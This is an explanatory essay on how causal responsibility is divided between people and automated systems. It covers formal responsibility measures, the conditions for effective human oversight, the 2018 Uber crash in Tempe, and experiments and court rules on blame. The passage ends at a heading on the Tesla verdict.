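The combined estimate is 0.58 away from the alarm's estimate and 0.16 away from the person's. The person's share is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 79% when calculated from the unrounded distances. The person supplied most of the information, even though the system was generally better at telling signals from noise, because this particular evidence was so strong.

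Accepting the case had an expected payoff of 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4, and rejecting it had an expected payoff of −0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6. Rejection therefore scores 1, which means it was fully reasonable. But the case was one of the 8% that are signals, so the person lost 20. One line of the paper misprints the payoff for a miss as 20, but the calculation uses −20.

The 79% is not the person's share of the loss, because the other 21% is the alarm's part in forming the estimate, and the alarm was right. It raised the estimated chance of a signal from 1% to 8%, which made the harmful decision slightly less attractive. Dividing the loss 79 to 21 would therefore penalise the system for a correct alarm.

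The information measure also assumes that the person combined the evidence perfectly. An investigator can rarely check this and may not know exactly how strong the person's evidence was. Douer and Meyer therefore treat the figure as a benchmark for what a rational person would have contributed.

The reasonableness score has a different weakness because it depends on the units used for payoffs. In another of their cases, the two options are nearly equal and the worse one scores 78%. If the investigator counted in dollars instead of tens of dollars, every payoff would be ten times as large and the same choice would score about 9%. A score of 1 is easy to interpret, but scores between 0 and 1 mean little unless everyone uses the same scale.

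Douer and Meyer put the person's contribution at zero, without needing either measure, when the system chose and carried out the action by itself, as in automatic emergency braking. This is right for the braking, but the driver may have caused the emergency by following too closely, or may have had time to cancel the braking and failed to.

### Several decisions in a row

Accidents often follow a series of decisions in which each party reacts to the other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies such sequences, including ones in which each party sees only part of the situation.

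In an example from a paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the poisoned wine. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice was a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so in the paper's words the bodyguard "had no control over the final outcome".

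A driver can be in the same position as the bodyguard. Suppose the machine in the steering example follows a path that requires a 3-degree turn and corrects for whatever the driver does. If the driver steers 14 degrees, the machine steers about 1.7 degrees the other way and the car still turns 3 degrees. The driver's steering was a cause of the collision if the investigator holds the machine's steering at 0, but only the machine's steering was a cause if the investigator lets the machine react as programmed. It seems better to let the machine react, since the investigator wants to know what would have happened if the driver had steered harder.

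Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a minimal set of acts that would have had to change to prevent the outcome. An act in this set is part of the cause only if the party that took it would have had the same information in the altered version of events as it really had. Otherwise, the act is just a condition.

They also found that, under Chockler and Halpern's measure, a party can lower its degree of responsibility by planning to make more mistakes. Suppose an assassin poisons the victim's water and has a second chance to do so later. The assassin's degree of responsibility is 1 if they would not have tried again, but only 1/2 if they would have, because preventing the death would then have taken two changes. Similarly, a braking system that failed once and would have failed again a second later could seem half as responsible as one that would have worked the second time. The measures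 that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose remove this advantage and give the assassin a degree of 1 in both cases.

When the definitions were tested on simulated rounds of a card game called Goofspiel, correcting the problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% under one way of assigning responsibility and up to 112% under another. We cannot tell from a card game how often the definitions would disagree about real accidents, but the differences are large enough to matter when they do.

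To use this approach, the investigator must know what each party knew at each step and how it would have acted in situations that never arose. The manufacturer may be able to test how a machine would have acted by running its software again with different inputs, but the investigator has to guess how a person would have acted. If any party's behaviour is partly random, several causal models can fit the evidence equally well but imply different answers about what would have happened. Searching for causes can also take a great deal of computation. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) try to reduce it in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*.

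### Comparing the system with a person working alone

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* offers a simpler approach when an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. It separates inevitable errors, which the person would also have made working alone, from avoidable ones. The paper's conclusion distinguishes flagged from unflagged cases for avoidable errors, but its formal definitions do so for inevitable errors.

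The paper tests the approach on chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. A weak image classifier served as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. Together they made 158 errors.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The doctor |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

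The 83 errors in the middle row are the most debatable. The AI's wrong diagnosis was decisive in each, but its failure to ask for help was not, since the doctor would have been wrong too. The paper accepts this but still holds the designers of the flagging responsible, because an AI should always consider whether a person could help. This may be a good rule for designers, but a rule about their duties doesn't show what they caused.

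The approach also has trouble when the AI misleads a person. Suppose the AI flags an X-ray but shows the doctor a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor accepts it but would have been right without it. The error counts as avoidable, so the approach holds the AI and the designers responsible for not asking the doctor, although the AI did ask. The same problem would arise if a factory inspector approved a faulty circuit board only because a classifier scored it highly. The paper does not cover sequences of decisions.

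### Reducing someone else's options

For traffic, George and colleagues measure what proportion of another party's safe moves an act removes. They compare the act with a baseline they call the *move de rigueur*, which is the move people would expect given custom or law.

(safe moves after the expected move − safe moves after the actual move) / safe moves after the expected move

A positive result means that the act restricted the other party, and a negative one means that it gave them more room. The choice of baseline can reverse the sign. The car that moved closer to its neighbour scored one sixth because it left the neighbour five safe moves, compared with six if it had stayed put. If the car had instead been expected to advance two spaces, which would have left the neighbour only four safe moves, the same move would score −0.25 and count as giving the neighbour more room.

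*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure from a grid to continuous movement. When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down, the robot scores 0.3 and the pedestrian −0.1. In a simulated collision, one party accelerates into another that is slowing slightly. The rear party removes half of the front party's safe options, and the front party removes a fifth of the rear party's. George and colleagues suggest that separate figures like these could help to divide the cost of damage to each vehicle.

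The measure fails when either of two parties would have blocked a third on its own. If two vehicles close in on a stationary one from opposite sides and either would have hit it, removing one of them frees no safe moves, so both score 0. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which is more sensible. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by also measuring the effect of groups. In its simulation of a robot crossing a path used by seven pedestrians, the individual measure showed the robot restricting three of them, while the group measure showed it restricting all seven, in some cases only together with another pedestrian.

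These measures treat a car as a single party, so an investigator could use them to calculate how much the car restricted a pedestrian, and then use a counterfactual test to find out whether the driver or the machine could have prevented that restriction.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the investigator must know | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | What would have happened without the act | Several acts were each enough |
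| Degree of responsibility, 1/(N+1) | All the relevant facts and how they affect one another | One party reacts to the other |
| Information and reasonableness measures | The machine's accuracy, the person's evidence and the payoffs | Someone reads the person's part as a share of the harm |
| Causes in a sequence of decisions | What each party knew and how it would have acted in other situations | Several causal models fit the evidence |
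| Avoidable and inevitable errors | What the person would have decided alone | The machine's advice misled the person |
| Reduction of safe moves | Everyone's position and possible moves, and the expected move | People disagree about the expected move |

George and colleagues warn that their measure can't be compared straightforwardly with the others, because it concerns a party's safety at one instant rather than a particular event. The other measures can differ widely on the same decision. For the person who rejected the alarm and missed a signal, the degree of responsibility is 1, because accepting the case would have prevented the loss. Their degree of blame is 0.08, because they knew there was an 8% chance of a signal. They supplied 79% of the information, and their choice was fully reasonable. They would also have rejected the case without the alarm, so if we treat the alarm as a flag,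 the error was inevitable and the person is responsible for it.

These answers are consistent because each concerns something different. Someone deciding whether to discipline the person should give most weight to how reasonable the choice was and to the degree of blame, since both depend on what the person knew. The degree of responsibility would be 1 even if the person had rejected the case without looking at it.

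## Can a supervisor still change the outcome?

To decide whether a supervisor could have prevented an accident, an investigator has to know whether the supervisor was paying attention, understood what was going wrong, and had the authority, a working control and enough time to act. Many supervisors lack at least one of these.

### What effective supervision requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can supervise an AI system effectively only if they meet four conditions. On this account, an official overseeing a system that ranks university applicants would have to meet all four.

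- Causal power: the official can make a real difference, for example by overriding the ranking.
- Epistemic access: the official knows enough to recognise an unfair ranking and to predict what an override will do.
- Self-control: the official can choose any available course of action and follow through, which an exhausted person may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the official wants to reduce the risks. A racist official who marks down applicants of colour may meet every other condition and still fail this one.

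The last condition matters for good supervision but not for causal influence, since the racist official changes many outcomes. An official without epistemic access can also change outcomes, but only blindly, like an inspector who rejects products without being able to see them.

Causal power requires both authority and a working control. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They count an unattractive option as real, even if using it would halt a whole production line. The distinction is less clear in practice, because they also note that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding, and an option that nobody dares to use has little effect on outcomes.

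A shortage of time undermines the other conditions, so this scheme does not list time separately. A supervisor with a few seconds may not work out what is happening, and may not even reach the button if there is only a fraction of a second. The scheme treats attention as part of self-control. If a job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, Sterz and colleagues conclude that the supervision is ineffective, however conscientious the supervisor. This seems right, and it means that an employer can cause a lapse of attention by designing the job badly.

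Even a willing expert can run short of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Those who looked for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases had a better experience.

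### Duty without authority

Some supervisors have a duty but no authority to fulfil it, a double bind that Douer and Meyer describe. Suppose the university official has to certify that each ranking is fair, but only the software company can change a ranking, and it answers complaints after the university has made its offers. Even if the official understands the problem perfectly, their signature does not affect who gets an offer.

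Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that this kind of supervision creates an illusion of human control. The illusion can itself do harm if the university drops other safeguards because it believes someone is checking.

People seem to notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less than those with one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These feelings matched their situation, but the study didn't measure how much participants actually contributed.

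### Bainbridge's ironies

Giving the supervisor full authority and a way to take over is the usual remedy, but it may not be enough, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a factory or power station, the rest is usually watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong, so the operator no longer does the easy, routine work but must still handle the rare and difficult interventions.

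Operators also stay skilled by doing routine work. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary operation.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly hasn't had that preparation and must act on very little information. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until the fault is beyond control.

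Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer is faster and takes more into account, the operator can't verify its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She calls this "an impossible task". That is too strong for systems whose mistakes are obvious to people, such as a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian, but it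 fits systems whose mistakes people can't tell apart from correct decisions.

The evidence that automation erodes skill is weaker than one might expect. De Winter and colleagues point out that a proper test would compare a group that used automation for a long time with a group that did without it, which is hard to arrange. One study found that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups flew different aircraft. In a 1958 experiment, people who had learned to keep a model plane level did worse after a break of one or two years, then recovered within about 15 minutes. Such a quick recovery would help a plant operator who has time to get back into practice, but not a driver who has two seconds to respond.

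Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. In her view, engineers shouldn't build a system if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

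### How long drivers need

Researchers have studied takeovers most closely in driving. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. Simulator studies show that some drivers sometimes fail to take over in time, and that mistakes are common when the warning comes late. The average takeover time is therefore a poor guide for designers, who have to allow for the slowest drivers as well as typical ones.

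Researchers usually discuss giving drivers 10 to 30 seconds' warning before they must take over from a car that lets them do something else. Mercedes-Benz designed its system to give 10 seconds and limited it to certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the car covers about 170 metres in 10 seconds. At twice the speed it would cover over 330, so it would have to recognise a problem from much further away.

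City streets rarely allow ten seconds' warning. A test car that Uber ran in 2018 had a laser scanner with a range of just over 100 metres and radar with a range of 180 metres. At its top permitted speed of 45 miles an hour, the car would reach a stationary object 180 metres away in about nine seconds, and one 100 metres away in about five. Even if it recognised every object perfectly, it could not have given a driver ten seconds' notice of an obstacle that its sensors had to find.

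### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car driven by Uber's automated system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what happened by combining the car's data with video of the operator.

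| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other", and at times predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
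| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
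| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The system had over five seconds of data on the pedestrian but never predicted her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

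They had added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding its maximum permitted braking, which was less than the brakes could deliver.

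An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Until 3.9 seconds before impact the car was on a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. It then entered a straight, lit stretch 243 feet from the point of impact, with the pedestrian in plain view. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time, and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

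The limit of 1.9 seconds looks cautious, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. A braking car covers less ground in that time than one that keeps its speed. With the braking force that police measured at the site, the car could stop from 44 miles an hour in about 70 feet, which it covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. Full braking from about 1.2 seconds before impact might therefore just have stopped the car in time, if the brakes had responded instantly. The operator looked up slightly later, when she could only have made the collision less severe.

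A simulation by Volvo, which built the car, supports the later limit. The car came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. They prevented the collision in 17 versions, partly by giving her time to walk clear, and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

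Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might not have been enough by itself. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At 45 miles an hour, the car travels about 200 feet in three seconds, but the final alert came when it was only about 12 feet from impact.

The operator had the training and authority to intervene, and her controls worked. Touching the brake or turning the wheel would have switched the system off at once. But she was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system.

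The NTSB also called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Research on vigilance only partly excuses her, because she chose to start a video. But Uber could have foreseen from the same research that some operators would stop watching, and the NTSB found that the company had done too little about it. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

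Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system or the job. The operator had a few seconds to prevent this death, but Uber's managers had months in which they could have reviewed the videos, restored the second operator or found a way to keep Volvo's brakes working, as they did after the crash.

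### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

Uber's car used traded control, in which the operator had nothing to do until she took over. De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether she would have been more likely to see the pedestrian if she had been steering along with the machine. They describe the debate in their paper, after holding it in front of students for about ten years.

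David Abbink argues for haptic shared control. He attributes problems such as inattention, fading skill and misplaced trust to making drivers take turns with the machine, rather than to automation itself. Taking turns, or traded control, works in aviation because airlines select and train their pilots, who usually have more time to react. Ordinary drivers have neither advantage. If they steer continuously, they can correct the machine as soon as it goes wrong. Abbink cites a simulator study in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while those who had let the machine steer ran off it.

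Joost de Winter replies that shared control keeps human error in the system and brings little benefit. In one simulator study, drivers with shared steering strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 8.7 without it, but they also drove about 8 kilometres an hour faster. Driver and machine may also steer in different directions when one wants to change lanes and the other doesn't. A silent failure just before a curve is a very unlucky combination, so an experiment built around one is little help in estimating how many people each design would kill.

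De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering around pedestrians. De Winter estimates that if the automation steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and caused a crash in the rest, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions under full automation. Under shared control, there would be 55 collisions if the automation pushed hard on the wheel and 228 if it pushed gently.

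These figures support machine control in an emergency, but they don't show that taking turns keeps drivers able to act. In the machine-controlled version, the steering wheel was disconnected from the tyres, so the driver could do nothing. Abbink's main question is how to preserve the driver's influence, and de Winter's is how to prevent the most crashes. Someone could accept both arguments and conclude that the safest design sometimes gives the driver no influence.

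Bastiaan Petermeijer, the paper's other author, suggests that the answer depends on the surroundings. On a simple road where the car can give long notice, the driver and the car can safely take turns, and the driver can do other things in between. In a more complicated setting, where the car may reach its limits without warning, the driver needs to have their hands on the wheel already. Petermeijer presents this as a hypothesis and adds that there is little evidence that holding the wheel keeps drivers attentive.

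This seems the most sensible position. It also suggests that Uber's arrangement was a poor fit for its route, because city traffic gave little warning and the design depended on a person with nothing to do. Abbink accepts that drivers should hand over control completely once carmakers are willing to take responsibility for what the automation does.

### When there is no time for a person

If the person has no time to act, the designer has to choose between a machine that acts alone and one that only warns. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare the two with probabilities. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver hasn't reacted. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, notices that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds in time:

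P(prevented by warning) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction noticed) × P(driver responds)

If the computer brakes by itself, the last term disappears:

P(prevented by braking) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction noticed)

For example, if the computer recognises 95% of dangers and notices the driver's inaction 99% of the time, and 80% of drivers respond to a warning in time, warnings prevent 75% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Automatic braking never does worse than warnings on this measure, because warnings also depend on the driver responding. The formulas assume that the computer's two kinds of error are independent and that its brakes always work.

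False alarms are more harmful with automatic braking than with warnings. The computer is equally likely to raise one under either design, but an unnecessary warning is merely annoying, while unnecessary emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this without weighing the harms against the benefits, and the balance depends on how rare real dangers are. Suppose that 100 of a million situations in which the driver isn't braking are dangerous, and that the computer mistakes one safe situation in a thousand for a dangerous one. With the same detection rates as before, automatic braking would prevent about 19 more accidents than warnings would, but it would also brake unnecessarily about 990 times. That may still be worthwhile if most of those stops are harmless.

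The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. This suits a machine that can brake instantly, but it uses up the time a driver would need to respond to a warning. Uber's system waited a second to avoid false alarms, as a machine that acts alone might, but relied on the driver to act during that second without warning her.

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer could block the steering completely, which they call hard protection, or make the wheel stiffer, which they call soft protection. Hard protection prevents more accidents, but it also blocks a safe lane change if the computer is wrong. With soft protection, a determined driver can still turn the wheel and correct the computer's mistake.

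In simulator experiments by Inagaki and other colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. This distinction also helps in deciding when a machine should have the final say. If the driver could not have acted in time, automatic braking takes away no influence they could have used. Hard protection needs a better justification because it overrules a driver who is already acting.

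### A final say over a thousand targets

Military commanders often promise that a person will make the final decision. This guarantees the person authority but none of the other conditions. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes the use of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and it reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision.

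A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a single official had approved them all, they could hardly have done more than glance at each one. But if 50 teams had divided the work, each would have had over an hour per target, and staff may have studied some targets long before the war. The published figure therefore doesn't show whether people reviewed the targets carefully or hardly at all.

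Lack of time might not have been the main problem in the strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the intelligence was out of date, an official who checked the target against the same files would have approved it however long they took. They would have needed a newer image or a report from someone who knew the building was a school. If someone gave such a warning and was ignored, the failure was one of authority, because the person who understood the danger could not stop the strike.

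## Whom do people and courts hold responsible?

When a person and a machine fail together, people tend to blame the person more, even if the person had little chance of preventing the harm. Courts can divide responsibility more carefully, but the result depends on who was hurt and on whether the case is civil or criminal. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the operator.

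### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, reports five experiments in which Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. Awad and colleagues call this shared control, but it is closer to supervisory control because one driver only monitors the other. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in the first three experiments they also rated how much each had caused the death.

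In some stories, the primary driver stayed safely on course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the first experiment, participants rated the driver who made this mistake about 64 points higher than the other driver, and whether that driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. In other stories, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants rated the human higher than the machine.

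| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description of a clear mistake | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

In the first experiment, a machine that drove at the pedestrian scored lower with a human backup (57) than with a machine backup (68), although it did the same thing in both stories and its backup failed in the same way. Both cars had two drivers, so having another driver to blame can't by itself explain the lower score. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give the machine a degree of responsibility of 1 in both stories, because the machine could have prevented the death by itself.

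Awad and colleagues are unsure why this happens. People may find a voluntary act a better explanation than a physical cause, and may not know whether a machine's decision counts as voluntary. Participants gave the car and its manufacturer similar ratings, so some may have used "the car" to mean the manufacturer.

The paper predicts that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when the driver also made a mistake, and suggests that governments should set safety standards instead. The evidence for this prediction is weaker than it looks from the first two experiments. In the fifth experiment, which used a representative sample, 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more, but the average gap was only 2.6 points, down from 10.7 in the fourth. Both experiments used the same kind of article, so the drop probably reflects who took part. A jury drawn from the general public may be closer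 to the representative sample.

### Blame for crashes that drivers could hardly avoid

The secondary drivers in those stories could have swerved in time. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested a harder case. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to take over, and the car crashed.

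The driver was paying full attention in one version. In the others, the driver was looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants held the driver mainly responsible, rating the driver about 65 points higher than the car and 56 points higher than the manufacturer on a 100-point scale. Distracted drivers were rated about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, but it made no detectable difference whether they had chosen to read the news or their minds had wandered.

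Participants rated distracted drivers 31 points less aware of the situation, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to take control. But these ratings had almost no effect on how responsible they held the driver. When participants considered a driver 10 points more able to avoid the crash, they rated that driver less than one point more responsible, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from zero.

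Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because people should bear less responsibility for what they are less able to control. That objection is fair if the ratings express blame, but the researchers deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, covering legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. A participant who gave the driver 80 may have meant that watching the road was the driver's job, however little time the driver had.

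Beckers and colleagues cite other studies in which participants shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or override button. People therefore seem to consider whether a driver had controls, but not whether the driver had time to use them. This helps manufacturers, because leaving a steering wheel in a car is easier than giving every driver ten seconds' warning.

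Participants who mentioned faults in the car's design held the driver less responsible and the manufacturer more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a jury might judge differently after an expert explained how hard it is to take over suddenly.

### How operators judge themselves

How responsible operators feel depends on the choices they seem to have. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble. After each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose from six possible actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest.

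People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. People with one action could still refuse it, but did so only about 3% of the time. Their reduced sense of responsibility was reasonable, since the AI had in effect made the decision.

For the other groups, *Don't blame me* arranged the last video so that every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. People who had been able to choose still felt more responsible when questioned afterwards. They had also made more mistakes in the earlier videos, which may partly explain this.

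This could tempt designers to offer false choices. A company could give an operator one sensible option and one useless one, and the operator might feel fully responsible for a decision the machine had already made. The paper warns against this. It is less clear about how participants judged the AI. The abstract reports that the AI's rated responsibility did not change between the groups, but the results show a difference between people with one option and people with six.

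The students in Douer and Meyer's sorting experiments noticed when they contributed less, but they had real influence and constant feedback. Operators who have neither may judge their own contribution less accurately.

### Does a more intelligent machine get more blame?

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared an ordinary mechanical warning system for drivers with one that used AI. Participants regarded both as mere tools, but they held the AI system, and not the mechanical one, partly responsible for what happened.

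People also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed. A warning system can't steer, so the outcome in both cases depended on how the driver responded to the warning.

If people hold machines more responsible as the machines seem more intelligent, public opinion will move in the same direction as the human share of causal responsibility, which usually falls as machines improve. But the two could move at very different speeds, because these participants responded to the kind of technology, not to how well it worked. People might blame a poor warning system more than it deserves if it is described as AI, and not blame an excellent mechanical one at all.

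### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The operator then protects the technology's reputation and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

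One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. Much of the blame went to the operators, though they were acting on misleading information. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the cockpit's design and the airline's training had made them more likely.

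The drivers in Beckers and colleagues' stories fit Elish's description well, especially the fully attentive one, who did what the job required and still received most of the responsibility.

Some operators deserve blame even if they caused little of the outcome, because they had a duty to prevent it. A lifeguard who watches a film while a swimmer drowns did not put the swimmer in danger, but we blame the lifeguard because swimmers were relying on someone to watch. The operator in Tempe likewise had the job of watching the road but was streaming a television show, so her small part in designing and running the system does not excuse her.

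A duty can justify blame only if the person was able to fulfil it. Porter and colleagues' test of whether a duty is clear and achievable can help to judge this. The lifeguard could have looked up, but a driver who gets one second's warning may be unable to fulfil the duty, and a contract that requires constant readiness doesn't make people capable of it. Employers and manufacturers can therefore create a moral crumple zone by writing an impossible duty into the terms of use.

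Blaming an operator for watching television need not reduce the blame on a company that failed to check whether operators were watching the road, because blame is not a fixed quantity. In practice, however, investigators may stop once they find a person who plainly broke the rules, so even a justified accusation can protect the company. Elish's idea is most useful as a reason to keep investigating.

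### How courts divide fault

Damages differ from blame because courts have a fixed sum to divide. Under the rule of comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages add up to 100. If a cyclist suffers $100,000 of harm in a collision and is 20% at fault, the other party pays $80,000.

The jury sets these percentages without a formula like Douer and Meyer's, and it considers how badly each party behaved as well as what each one did. They therefore don't measure causal contribution. A jury might divide the fault 90 to 10 even if either party could have prevented the accident on its own.

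The same division of fault can lead to very different payments, depending on who was injured. In most US states, a claimant who bears most of the fault gets nothing, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. Suppose a jury finds a driver 67% at fault and the carmaker 33%. In those states, the carmaker would pay nothing to an injured driver but would have to pay an injured bystander.

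### The Tesla verdict

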